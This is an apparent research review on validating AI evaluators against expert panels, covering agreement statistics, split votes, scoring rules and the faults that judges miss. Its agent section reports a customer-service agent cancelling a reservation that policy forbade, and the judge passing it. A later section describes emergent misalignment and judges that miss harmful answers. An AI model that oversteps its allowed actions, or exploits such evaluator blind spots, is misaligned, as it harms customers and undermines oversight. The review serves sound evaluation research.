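Nakamura and colleagues attribute the overlap they found to ambiguity in the texts or the coding rules. Subasic and colleagues found much the same pattern but call it a measure of how difficult the data are. The two explanations suggest different remedies. In the earlier example of patient summaries, the paused medicine is an ambiguous case, so a clearer rubric would help. The missing drug is hard to catch because it appears only once in a long record, and more careful reading would help there.

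Both kinds of item can produce split votes, low model confidence, and labels that change when the prompt is altered slightly. We therefore cannot distinguish them by breaking down agreement by vote, however many raters take part.

Rewriting the rule while keeping the texts the same is more informative. If raters disagreed because the rule was vague, a clearer one should increase their agreement, as it did in the codebook experiment. Ambiguity probably explains much of the disagreement on that task. But the experiment covered only one of the 14 tasks, and clearer rules can also help raters with hard texts by telling them what to look for.

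If raters disagree only because an item is hard, giving them more time or showing them what they overlooked should settle the disagreement. In the software study by Zhuge and colleagues, raters resolved every first-round split through discussion, so many of the splits may have been oversights, although persuasion could also explain the agreement.

The coders' lack of specialist knowledge could also cause difficulty. Nakamura and colleagues compared the coders' labels with those of the original annotators for three studies and with those of subject specialists for two. They found no systematic evidence that the coders disagreed with these people more than with one another, so lack of expertise is less likely to be the main cause.

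The similar performance of recent medium-sized and large models is harder to interpret. The texts may be ambiguous, so that a more capable model has no right answer to find and its agreement with the coders should not rise much. Or the texts may be hard and the coders often wrong, in which case a more capable model would disagree with them where it is right. An answer key that doesn't depend on the raters would distinguish these explanations, but political texts of this kind have none.

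Votes also can't be used to identify items on which everyone makes the same mistake. If all three experts overlook the missing drug, the summary counts as a unanimous pass. The share of disagreement on split items is therefore a poor measure of how much falls on hard items in general.

### Dropping the split items

Some researchers remove items on which the experts disagree before they calculate κ. In the hypothetical study, this removes 20 outputs and 8 of the 12 disagreements between the AI evaluator and the panel, which raises κ from 0.71 to 0.87 without any change to the evaluator. The higher figure measures how well the evaluator reproduces labels that all the experts accept, but it is a poor guide to routine use because new outputs have no expert votes to show which ones would divide the panel and should be removed.

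*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to work out the effect in a real study. Hippo is a memory system for AI agents, including those that carry out tasks on websites. An AI evaluator examines runs that passed the official scoring and flags those that succeeded by luck, such as when the agent stopped early and the scoring accepted an empty answer. Two people checked 200 of these runs, half of them flagged. They agreed on 195, for a κ of 0.95.

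Song and colleagues excluded the five disagreements and one inconclusive case. On the remaining 194 runs, the AI evaluator matched the human label 183 times, for a κ of 0.89. All six excluded runs were among the 100 that the evaluator had flagged, out of 200 in total. Counting all six against the evaluator would lower κ to 0.83, and counting them all in its favor would leave it at 0.89. The exclusion made little difference overall because the two people rarely disagreed.

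The exclusions mattered more on one of the five websites, an administration page for an online shop, where the two people disagreed on 4 of 40 runs. The published κ there is 0.83, and people confirmed 13 of the 16 remaining flags, or 81 percent. With the four runs restored, κ could be from 0.65 to 0.85, and the share of correct flags from 65 to 85 percent. Song and colleagues note that their statistics do not correct for the exclusions, and they publish the counts needed for this calculation.

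Excluding items that split the experts can lower the AI evaluator's measured agreement. In the study of disputed answers, it would do so for the labels on what happened to the claim, because the evaluator matched fewer than half of the labels the two experts agreed on.

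## What does a split expert vote mean, and how should it be scored?

A 2 to 1 vote shows that one expert disagreed, but not why. The reason matters because only some splits have a right answer that a second look would find. A split can come from a slip by one expert, a vague rubric, missing evidence, or a defensible difference of professional judgement. The earlier example of a patient summary that leaves out a blood thinner can illustrate all four causes.

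### Telling the causes apart

Suppose one expert overlooks the drug in a long record and passes the summary. This kind of slip is recognizable because the expert changes the label as soon as someone points to the passage, without needing to be persuaded. Experts also tend to slip on different items, and an expert who labelled the same item again a month later might not repeat the mistake.

If the rubric is vague, the experts agree about what is in the record and disagree only about what a phrase in the rubric means, such as whether a patient is "currently taking" a drug that the surgeon has paused. These splits cluster on one criterion, and a clearer definition removes many of them, as it apparently did in Nakamura and colleagues' codebook experiment.

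Evidence is missing if the record mentions the pause but not whether it has ended. Experts may then split because they guess differently, but they would all name the same missing fact and would agree if they had it. Rewording the rubric would not help. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* makes a similar distinction between ambiguity, where an instruction gives too little context, and vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined.

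Experts can also agree on the facts and on what the rubric means, but disagree about whether the omission is serious enough to fail the summary. In that case, they keep their labels after hearing each other's reasons, and each can state a principle that also explains their labels on other items. Consistent strictness isn't enough to show that an expert has such a principle, because misreading the rubric can also make an expert consistently strict.

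### Oncologists reading the same records

Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, tested an AI system that answers questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer whose treatment can fill hundreds of documents. To build the reference answers, they posed five questions about each of 100 patients and had two of four oncologists answer each question independently. Some answers could be looked up in one document, such as whether the patient was taking a certain drug. Others required applying several criteria across the record, such as whether the patient qualified for a cell therapy. Agreement between the oncologists (κ) was 0.69 on the simplest questions and 0.57 on the most complex.

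The two oncologists gave the same answer to 326 of the 500 questions, and both abstained on 29. A senior haematologist reviewed the other 145 with both answers side by side, settled 143 of them, and sorted those into categories. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Adjudicator's category | Meaning | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent answers | Same content, different wording or format | 56 | 39.2% |
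| Clinically insignificant | An error or omission that would not alter a decision | 52 | 36.4% |
| Clinically significant | Different conclusions, with different consequences for care | 12 | 8.4% |
| Ambiguous question or evidence | Too little in the record, or more than one defensible reading | 10 | 7.0% |
| One oncologist abstained | No category assigned | 8 | 5.6% |
| Different level of detail | Both correct | 5 | 3.5% |

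In 61 cases, the oncologists differed only in wording or detail. Counting these as agreements would raise the share of questions they agreed on from 65 to 77 percent. Such differences can't arise with pass/fail labels, so the 74 substantive disagreements are more relevant to an expert panel that grades outputs. Of these, 70 percent were clinically insignificant, 16 percent significant and 14 percent ambiguous.

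These categories only partly match the four causes. The insignificant disagreements are slips by definition, but the significant ones are defined by their consequences, so they could be slips or differences of judgement. The ambiguous ones combine vague questions with missing evidence. The study suggests that slips cause most splits when the answer is somewhere in the record, but it cannot show how often the oncologists' professional judgement differed. One person, who had also drafted the questions, made all these classifications without a second review.

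The ten ambiguous questions still received a single reference answer. Moll and colleagues saw the effect of this when they examined the 115 questions on which the AI system differed from the reference in one run. The haematologist judged that for 39 of them, both answers were acceptable or the question was ambiguous. Accepting the system's answers in those cases would have raised its agreement with the reference from 77.8 percent to as much as 86 percent.

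The number of disagreements also doesn't show how serious they are. The system made errors on 12.2 percent of questions, and the oncologists disagreed on 13.6 percent, either because of an error or because they reached different conclusions. But 33 of the system's 57 errors were clinically significant, compared with 12 of the oncologists' 64 disagreements. The comparison is uneven, as the paper notes, because the oncologists were assessed before adjudication and the system was assessed against the finished reference.

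### Psychiatrists judging chatbot replies

In psychiatry, the record often cannot settle the question. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists evaluated 360 chatbot replies to messages written as if by people with mental health problems. After a 90-minute calibration session, each psychiatrist independently scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as correctness, empathy and potential harm, which produced 1,080 annotations of eight scores each.

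The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), roughly the share of score variation that comes from differences between the replies rather than from raters or error. The ICC ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" to 0.295 for active listening. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor. Like weighted κ, the ICC falls when the items differ little from one another.

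A second measure of disagreement is the average distance of the three scores from their mean. It is 0.44 points when one score is a point away from two identical ones, and 0.67 for scores of 3, 4 and 5. It was 0.46 for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), 0.57 for replies that risked supporting self-harm, and 0.60 for those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts. It was slightly higher still, at 0.602, for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, although the abstract describes suicide and self-harm as the most divisive category. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD has a p-value of 0.022, which is weak evidence if the researchers chose those two of the ten risk types after seeing the results.

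Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as structured disagreement in which some raters scored high when others scored low. That is true of the raters' averages but not necessarily of individual replies. If three raters gave every reply a 2, 3 and 4 respectively, alpha would be about −0.5.

One psychiatrist, Expert C, came close to doing that by giving 332 of the 360 replies (92 percent) a 2 for boundaries. The paper stresses that C gave a 2 to 96 percent of the replies that Expert A gave a 4, but that is close to C's overall rate, so C's score depended little on A's.

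Interviews after the scoring explain C's pattern. C gave a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More generally, A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, B asked whether it would keep a person engaged and seeking help, and C emphasized the user's culture and circumstances.

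The interviews are good evidence that C's low boundary scores were deliberate, but weaker evidence for three distinct clinical frameworks, because only one person represents each framework. No one scored the same reply twice, so the study cannot show how much of the disagreement came from slips.

The paper also contradicts itself on the harm scores, first defining 5 as the best score on every factor and later treating high harm scores as a sign of greater harm. C's averages on the two harm factors, 4.73 and 4.78, were the highest of the three raters. If 5 is the best score, C found the replies less harmful than the other two raters did. The description of C as consistently demanding depends on the opposite reading, in which C found them the most harmful.

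### Averaging and adjudicating

Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging hides these differences. If A gives a reply 4 for boundaries and C gives it 2, the average is 3, although neither psychiatrist considers the reply middling. The researchers call averaging a policy choice because it determines which errors a system makes and who bears the risk. For example, strict disclaimers may discourage people from relying too heavily on a chatbot but drive away those who have no other support.

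In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), Jafari says that averaging experts' opinions would not reveal the truth, whether there were 3, 10 or 1,000 experts. The researchers informally polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, and their opinions on safety, empathy and correctness were almost evenly split. This suggests that the disagreement among the study's three psychiatrists was not unusual.

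However, more experts would make the average more stable. By the standard formula, the pooled ICC of 0.27 for one psychiatrist rises to 0.53 for the average of three and would reach about 0.79 for ten. A large panel could therefore measure the balance of professional opinion quite well, but it could not determine whether a chatbot ought to follow it.

The researchers also give three reasons not to have someone adjudicate the disagreements. First, the psychiatrists had already had a calibration session, and longer discussion might produce conformity instead of independent judgement. Second, they disagreed about what a chatbot should do, so settling the disagreement would require one of them to give up a considered position. Third, adjudication assumes that a correct answer exists, but Expert B said there is "no blood test for a good response."

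These objections are much weaker when the dispute is about a fact. Whether a myeloma patient received a drug before a certain date does not depend on anyone's clinical philosophy. Moll and colleagues' adjudicator had the same records as the oncologists, followed a rule for conflicting documents, and could reject both answers. Keeping an error in the reference answers out of respect for diverse opinions would only penalise an AI evaluator that had read the record correctly.

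Many disputed criteria combine a question of fact with a question of judgement. For example, anyone can check whether a reply tells the user that it comes from an AI, but whether a reply without that statement is acceptable is a judgement. If the rubric separated the two questions, an adjudicator could settle the first and the panel could record its split on the second. A stricter rubric could also make A and C give the same score, but only because someone had decided which of them to follow.

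### What a forced choice conceals

An expert who finds both labels reasonable usually has to choose one anyway. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call it "rating indeterminacy" when a rater could consider more than one label correct. They compare forced choices with "response sets", in which raters select every label they find reasonable. On a pass/fail task, adding a "maybe" option that means "both are reasonable" collects the same information.

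An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), describes how opinions become votes:

O = F(Eθ*)

Here θ* gives the share of raters who would endorse each response set after careful thought, E gives the probabilities of slips, and F gives the probabilities that a rater with a given response set chooses each label. O is the resulting distribution of votes.

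The same expert opinions can produce different vote splits. Suppose 40 percent of experts consider only "fail" reasonable, 20 percent consider only "pass" reasonable, 40 percent accept both, and nobody votes by mistake. If the experts who accept both choose "fail" a quarter of the time, 50 percent of the votes are fails. If they choose it three quarters of the time, 70 percent are. An even split could come from two firmly opposed camps or from a panel whose members all find both labels reasonable.

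Forcing experts to choose one label can distort the choice of an AI evaluator. Suppose all the experts consider both "pass" and "fail" reasonable for 20 outputs, but choose "pass" when forced. An evaluator that also considers both reasonable but chooses "fail" when forced will disagree with them on all 20. Another evaluator that wrongly considers "fail" unreasonable will match them every time. The second evaluator agrees more with the forced labels, but the first would be better for a hospital that wants to flag every summary that experts could reasonably fail.

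Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. In the worst case, evaluators selected by their agreement with forced choices performed 31 percent worse than those selected with response sets. The framework treats careful response sets as the target, which gives selection by response sets a built-in advantage, so the result is most relevant to people who care about the full range of reasonable labels.

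The correction is also hard to apply to existing data. Most datasets contain only forced choices, so researchers have to estimate E and F or collect new ratings. The model assumes that E and F are the same for every rater, which would fail if some experts habitually choose the stricter label when undecided. Asking new raters for all the labels they consider reasonable avoids guessing how they choose when undecided.

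Noisy labels can also make a poor evaluator look good. In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined a dataset in which five people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They ran the AI evaluator, Claude 3 Sonnet, 20 times on each item and compared its most common label with the human majority label. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

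| Items | Share of dataset | Between people | AI with human majority | AI with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Fewer than four agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.93 |

Over the whole dataset, the evaluator seems to match the majority as well as people match one another, but it falls clearly short on the unanimous items. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that its apparent equality with people is largely due to noisy labels. They also show that random labelling can seem to rival people on divisive pass/fail items, because either label matches one of two people who disagree.

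The human figures in the lower rows partly reflect how the items were sorted. Human agreement has to be 1.00 on items chosen because all five people agreed, but a sixth person would probably not match all of those labels. The gap of 0.17 therefore overstates how much less the evaluator agrees with the panel than another person would. Still, the evaluator disagreed with the panel on 11 percent of the unanimous items, which the overall alpha does not show.

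### Scoring one item in four ways

Suppose two experts failed the summary that omits the paused blood thinner and one passed it. The table gives the AI evaluator's score for each possible label under four scoring rules. The last column applies each rule to the hypothetical study of 100 outputs, where the experts split on 20.

| Rule | AI says fail | AI says pass | Score in the whole study |
|---|---|---|---|
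| Majority label | 1 | 0 | 88% |
| Exclude split items | Not counted | Not counted | 95% |
| Distribution of votes | 0.67 | 0.33 | 86.7% |
| Any label an expert gave | 1 | 1 | 96% |

When the target is the distribution of votes, the score is 1 minus the absolute difference between the evaluator's probability of "fail" and the share of experts who voted "fail". If two thirds of the experts voted "fail", an evaluator that answers "fail" is treated as giving it a probability of 1 and scores 1 − 0.33 = 0.67. An evaluator that gives "fail" a 60 percent probability scores 0.93.

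Scoring against the **majority label** works well if the lone dissenter made a mistake. If three experts were each right 92.8 percent of the time and made independent errors, the majority would be right on about 93 percent of split items. But if the two experts who failed the summary missed the note about the pause, this rule marks the correct answer wrong. It also treats a narrow majority on a matter of judgement as fact.

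**Exclusion.** This rule is reasonable while researchers repair a vague rubric, as long as they report how many items they dropped.

Scoring against the distribution of votes is the most informative rule when the experts hold different defensible positions, but three votes give a poor estimate of opinion in a profession. If two of three randomly chosen experts fail a summary, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all experts who would fail it runs from 9 to 99 percent. The rule also treats experts' accidental errors as opinions.

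Running an AI evaluator repeatedly is not a reliable way to obtain its distribution over labels. In Elangovan and colleagues' data, the evaluator's agreement with itself was still 0.93 on the items that most divided people. Researchers could instead prompt it to estimate the share of experts who would choose each label. To compare distributions of subjective ratings, Elangovan and colleagues propose binned Jensen-Shannon divergence.

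If matching **any expert's label** counts as correct and there are only two labels, even an evaluator that guesses at random gets full credit on every split item. These items therefore guarantee the evaluator 20 of the 96 percentage points in the table. After correction for chance, κ is 0.87, the same as when split items are excluded.

The rule is more useful on a longer scale. If psychiatrists split between 2 and 4 when rating a reply, the rule can still rule out a 1 or a 5. Researchers also have to decide whether to accept a 3, which falls between the experts' ratings but matches neither.

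None of these rules works when evidence is missing. The record does not show whether the patient still takes the drug, so the best answer is "cannot tell." The rubric needs that label, and an evaluator that chooses it here should get credit. Moll and colleagues let their oncologists abstain for this reason.

A study can apply different rules to different splits once someone has examined why the experts disagreed, ideally without knowing which label came from the AI evaluator. Researchers can then correct slips and vague criteria but keep the full vote on disputed judgements. Jafari and colleagues would also send a reply to a person if it resembles those on which experts strongly disagreed. New replies have no expert votes, so the AI evaluator would have to recognise such cases itself, and it can hardly report them if it may answer only "pass" or "fail".

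## Where do AI evaluators go wrong when the experts agree?

In the hypothetical study, all three experts gave the same 20 outputs a failing grade, and the AI evaluator passed two of them. Three people who grade separately rarely imagine the same fault, so the evaluator probably missed something in both. The miss rate is 10 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 1 to 32 percent, but whether the two misses have the same cause matters more.

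If the evaluator misses a wrong dose in one patient summary and a wrong date in the other, the errors look random, and a second run or another model might well catch them. But if both summaries omit a medicine the patient is taking, and the evaluator never detects such omissions, it will pass every summary with that error. This is a novel domain failure mode, a type of field-specific error that the evaluator's rubric, examples or training did not prepare it to detect. Unlike random errors, these errors share a cause, mostly go in one direction, and tend to recur when another model does the grading.

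κ barely registers a blind spot of this size. If the evaluator had caught both summaries, κ would have been 0.77 instead of 0.71. Running the evaluator again would not reveal the problem either, because it would miss the same fault each time.

In 2024, Annalisa Szymanski and colleagues found that experts in dietetics and mental health agreed with an AI evaluator's choice between two answers only about two thirds of the time. More recent studies give more detail on what the evaluators miss.

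### Facts missing from clinical notes

AI evaluators miss some faults because the rubric does not mention them. Clinicians would probably object to the note in Abou Mrad and colleagues' example, which lacks the emergency instruction, even if no rubric told them to. An AI evaluator whose rubric does not cover follow-up instructions could pass it. Calibrating the evaluator against clinicians' grades can make it apply its existing criteria more consistently, but cannot add a missing criterion.

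Writing the criterion into the rubric may not be enough. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI evaluators detect a missing fact when they have the consultation transcript. The researchers checked and corrected a set of notes, then made copies with one error each. They removed a fact from 293 copies and added or altered one in the other 202.

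They built eight versions of an evaluator by varying whether it checked accuracy alone or both accuracy and completeness, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether they asked it once or eight times. The table gives the share of pairs in which the evaluator scored the faulty copy below the sound note, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.50.

| AI evaluator | Added or altered fact | Missing fact |
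|---|---|---|
| Worst of the eight versions on missing facts | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Best of the eight versions on missing facts | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Evaluator that the researchers' own company uses | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Two of the eight versions, run on a Gemini model | 0.95 and 0.96 | 0.55 and 0.68 |

In routine use, the evaluator has no sound copy of the note for comparison, which makes the task harder. The yes-or-no versions that checked completeness flagged 40 to 42 percent of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32 percent of the sound ones. The instruction to check completeness mostly made the evaluator flag more notes, whether or not a fact was missing.

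Fox and colleagues suggest this happens because an added fact gives the model a sentence to compare with the transcript, whereas a missing fact leaves no sentence to check. They therefore had the evaluator list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note. A multi-step version flagged 24.6 percent of the notes with missing facts and 2.7 percent of the sound ones. A single-prompt version flagged 36.9 and 6.2 percent.

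This supports the explanation, but restructuring the task may not account for all of the improvement. The single prompt scored only 0.55 on missing facts when the model had to answer without reasoning first, and the better result came from a run that allowed reasoning. The eight original versions were also run without reasoning, so their scores are a better guide to cheap, high-volume grading than to the best a model can do. Even the better method missed nearly two thirds of the faulty notes.

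Human reviewers miss many omissions too. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted faults, with little difference between omissions and factual errors. If three physicians each caught 30 percent of omissions independently, all three would flag only 2.7 percent of them and a majority would flag 22 percent, so most omissions would count as passes in the panel consensus. An evaluator that never noticed an omission could still agree well with such a panel, so the panel-only flags on unanimous items may account for only a small share of the omissions that evaluators miss.

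### What experts consider important

Even when an evaluator looks for the right kind of fault, it may judge that fault by the wrong standard. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three language models whether answers to patients' questions from two datasets, MedExpert and HealthBench, left out anything important. They then compared the models' scores with clinicians' judgments.

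The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen incomplete answer gets a worse score than a randomly chosen complete one. As with the paired notes, 0.50 is chance. AUC was 0.49 to 0.56 on MedExpert and 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench. To catch 90 percent of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90 percent of all answers.

The models' reasons often differed from the clinicians' even when the verdicts matched. Where both called an answer incomplete, they identified the same core omission only 24.6 percent of the time and entirely different ones 30.2 percent of the time. In an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician identified a missing warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the model identified missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as preeclampsia.

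In the hypothetical study, the panel and the AI evaluator both failed 24 outputs. If they named the same fault at the rate DeLucia and colleagues found, they would agree on the reason for only about six. A developer who used the evaluator's comments to repair the others might not fix the fault the experts found, and this problem would not show up in κ.

When the models and clinicians disagreed, the models often faulted answers for leaving out details that clinicians considered optional. They also passed answers with omissions that clinicians considered serious, and in 49 to 77 percent of these cases their explanations did not mention the omission. The clinicians seem to share an unwritten standard for what a patient most needs to know, and the models seem to apply a different one.

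The study has two weaknesses as evidence about experts. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three evaluators, also decided whether the reasons matched. On HealthBench, clinicians wrote the criteria, but GPT-4.1 decided which answers met them. On MedExpert, no evaluator did much better than chance. Those results are more convincing because clinicians themselves marked the omissions in the answers.

Adding graded examples to the prompt made the models call more answers incomplete. The effect on AUC varied by model, although DeLucia and colleagues describe it as flat. With the simplest rubric on HealthBench, Llama's AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63, while GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58. Without examples, Llama had called almost every answer complete, so its scores gave little basis for ranking them. Examples can therefore help a model that barely uses the scale, but even with them, no model came close to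 the clinicians' judgment.

Researchers can write down part of what experts take for granted. When Fox and colleagues asked two language models to rate the importance of details in a consultation, κ between the models was only 0.18. Two models using a written severity rubric reached 0.66, although the models and items were also different. A clinician who had no part in the study later applied the rubric to 12 findings from a related audit, giving the same grade on nine and differing by one grade on the other three.

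Scientific fields also have unwritten standards, and *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when a model does not know them. In the study, 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. They first judged whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they judged how significant it was, and if it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether it had enough evidence behind it.

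The researchers used the scientists' comments to identify 16 weaknesses that recurred in the AI reviews but not in the human ones. Three accounted for most of the incorrect criticisms: the AI reviewers did not know the methodological conventions of a subfield, lost track of material spread over long papers and supplementary files, and treated minor issues as serious.

Rubrics rarely include conventions of this kind. For example, one human reviewer asked for a comparison with a particular simulation method because researchers commonly use it for small changes in a molecule's geometry. Someone outside that field would not know to expect the comparison, even with a general instruction to check the methodology.

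Kim and colleagues' result is indirect evidence about AI evaluators, because the models they studied chose what to criticise, which is a more open task than applying a fixed rubric. The models also made many good criticisms. But an evaluator that has to decide whether a method is "appropriate" needs the same knowledge of the field, and without it would probably make similar mistakes.

### Forbidden actions by customer-service agents

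An AI agent can change records as well as write text, so the fault may be in what it did rather than what it said. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports on 2,160 episodes of tau2-bench, which tests how agents handle requests from airline and retail customers. In one episode, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow anyone to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway. The conversation ended politely, and the AI evaluator passed the episode.

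Two people independently labelled 120 episodes, and their labels confirmed 11 in which the agent had changed the database when it should not have. The main AI evaluator passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on the set-up. Giving it the policy document or the complete transcript did not help. An evaluator based on a stronger model passed six.

These errors were systematic, since the main evaluator repeated its verdict on 98.2 percent of episodes when it graded them twice. It seems to have judged mainly how the conversation went, which is a poor guide when an agent grants a forbidden request and the customer leaves satisfied.

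With the policy document, the stronger model caught all 11 forbidden changes but also marked most of the correct episodes as failures. As with the clinical notes, extra guidance made the evaluator stricter without making it much better at telling good from bad. Im cites another study, of 9,876 tau2-bench runs, in which AI evaluators recognised failed runs with an AUC of at most 0.65.

A simple rule did better on the forbidden changes, catching all 11. It checked that the database changed if the task called for a change and stayed the same if it didn't. The rule had an advantage because it used the benchmark's answer key to determine which tasks called for a change, and a company with real customers has no such key. The rule would also pass an agent that made the wrong change, such as cancelling a different reservation, as long as the task called for some change. Still, the result shows that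 part of the information needed to catch these failures was in the record of actions, where a program can read it reliably.

Eleven cases are too few to estimate a miss rate precisely. If the stronger evaluator passed six of the 11, the 95 percent interval for its miss rate runs from about 23 to 83 percent. The main evaluator's miss rate was high even if it passed only 10 of the 11, which gives a lower limit of 59 percent.

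### Errors that go one way

If an evaluator's errors were random, it would be too lenient about as often as too strict, at least when passes and fails are equally common. Studies seldom report how many errors of each kind they found, but readers can often work out both counts from the published figures.

| Comparison | Items | AI too lenient | AI too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers with information missing, most lenient of four evaluators | 50 | 15 to 17 | 0 to 2 |
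| Misaligned answers, first audit | 320 | 7 | 3 |
| Misaligned answers, second audit | 80 | 20 | 0 |

The first row comes from *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026). Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations and had four chatbots reply. A good reply would admit that information was missing or ask for it, instead of answering confidently. Four AI evaluators and three physicians, including Afrasyab, judged 50 replies.

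The physicians' majority credited 27 of the replies, and the most lenient AI evaluator credited 42. That evaluator therefore wrongly credited 15 more replies than it wrongly rejected. The evaluators' κ with the physicians' majority was between 0.20 and 0.43, so the most lenient one can have wrongly rejected at most two replies.

However, some of these disagreements were over replies on which the physicians also disagreed with each other. One of the two independent physicians credited 26 replies and the other credited 35. The strictest AI evaluator credited 33, slightly fewer than the more lenient physician. The evaluators look clearly too permissive only when compared with the stricter physician or the majority.

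After the deletions, 14 of the 33 different prompts behind the 50 replies were still answerable, and seven were rewriting or administrative tasks, for which a confident reply may be fine. These prompts do not explain the evaluators' leniency. On the 28 replies to clinical questions that did lack relevant information, the evaluators gave credit 29 percentage points more often than the physicians' majority did, compared with 21 points over all 50. Afrasyab chose these 28 replies himself, so the larger gap is less convincing than if someone else had chosen them.

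The other two rows show that an evaluator can do well in one validation and badly in another. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model that has seen harmful examples on one topic starts giving harmful answers on unrelated topics. They showed language models reckless financial or sports advice, either as documents to consult or as examples of how to respond, and used Claude Opus 4.8 to find misaligned answers.

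Two annotators checked 320 of these answers without knowing the evaluator's verdicts, and a third person settled their few disagreements. κ between the evaluator and the final labels was 0.87. The evaluator found 40 of the 47 misaligned answers and raised three false alarms. With only ten errors, chance could easily produce a split of seven misses and three false alarms.

A different person then checked 80 answers, most of them from later experiments. In some of those experiments, the researchers had explicitly told the model to continue the harmful pattern. The rater confirmed all 14 answers that the evaluator had flagged and found 20 more that it had missed. The evaluator's sensitivity here was 41 percent, down from 85 percent, and κ would be about 0.45. If misses and false alarms were equally likely, 20 misses with no false alarms would be almost impossible.

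Nineteen of the 20 misses came from two groups of answers. When Gemini had instructions to continue the harmful pattern from earlier messages, the rater considered all 11 sampled answers misaligned and the evaluator flagged two. For attacks that asked a model to follow harmful text, the rater considered 14 of 16 answers misaligned and the evaluator flagged four.

The second audit overstates the evaluator's overall miss rate because Liu and colleagues deliberately oversampled hard cases and used only one rater. Ten of the 80 answers were included because the evaluator had scored them close to the cut-off or discarded them as incoherent. Up to half of the misses could therefore reflect where the researchers set the cut-offs rather than a failure to detect the harm. However, at least ten misses came from random samples of the later experiments, and the κ of 0.87 did not reflect them because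 the first audit contained no answers of that kind.

One-sided errors matter less when researchers only want to compare groups. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* measures how often vision-language models describe images in line with the Chinese government's official narrative, for example by calling detention facilities in Xinjiang "vocational training centers". Such answers are easy to miss because they are fluent and contain no refusal. Two AI evaluators labelled all 21,708 responses. In a sample, they agreed with the majority of three experts on 89.2 percent of the labels.

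According to the study, the evaluators' errors lower the measured rates, but its comparisons, expressed as odds ratios, still hold. Simple rates can illustrate this. If an evaluator finds 60 percent of the cases in every group and raises no false alarms, true rates of 20 and 10 percent will be measured as 12 and 6 percent, and the first group's rate will still be twice the second's.

This requires the evaluator to miss the same share of cases in each group, and the study's own results give reason to doubt that. Both evaluators labelled the same responses, but one found that the Chinese models used the official narrative about 1.6 times as much as the others, while the other found about 3.2 times. If both met this condition, they should have found nearly the same ratio, so at least one must have raised false alarms or missed more cases in one group than in the other. The direction of the difference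 is more certain than its size, since both evaluators and the human experts found it.

### Why more AI evaluators may not help

Researchers often try to correct an evaluator's errors by taking a majority vote of several models. Suppose three evaluators each miss 10 percent of the summaries that all the experts fail, or two in 20. If their errors are independent, the majority vote will miss only 2.8 percent. If they all miss the same two summaries because none of them notices that a medicine was left out, the vote will still miss 10 percent.

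The evidence suggests that AI evaluators share many errors. Afrasyab used evaluators from four companies and found a Fleiss's kappa of 0.65 among them, while each evaluator's kappa with the physicians' majority was only 0.20 to 0.43. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test of a pediatric decision-support system in which AI evaluators also agreed with one another more than with physicians. In that test, panels of several models agreed with the physicians no more closely than the best single model did.

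*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 AI evaluators with people on tests in eight languages used in India. It used a leave-one-out comparison so that averaging did not favor the AI. On subjective criteria, the evaluators agreed with one another as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58 to 66 percent as high. Combining evaluators moved the scores towards what the evaluators had in common rather than towards the human ratings.

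The earlier formula for a rater's correlation with an average shows how little averaging can achieve in this situation. If AI evaluators correlate at r_AA with one another and at r_AH with a person, the formula for the average of k evaluators becomes:

r_AH√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r_AA)

Suppose two people correlate at 0.60, two AI evaluators also correlate at 0.60, and an evaluator and a person correlate at 0.36. Averaging three evaluators raises 0.36 to 0.42, and averaging ten raises it to 0.45. Adding more evaluators cannot raise it above about 0.46, so even a very large panel would agree with a person less well than another person does.

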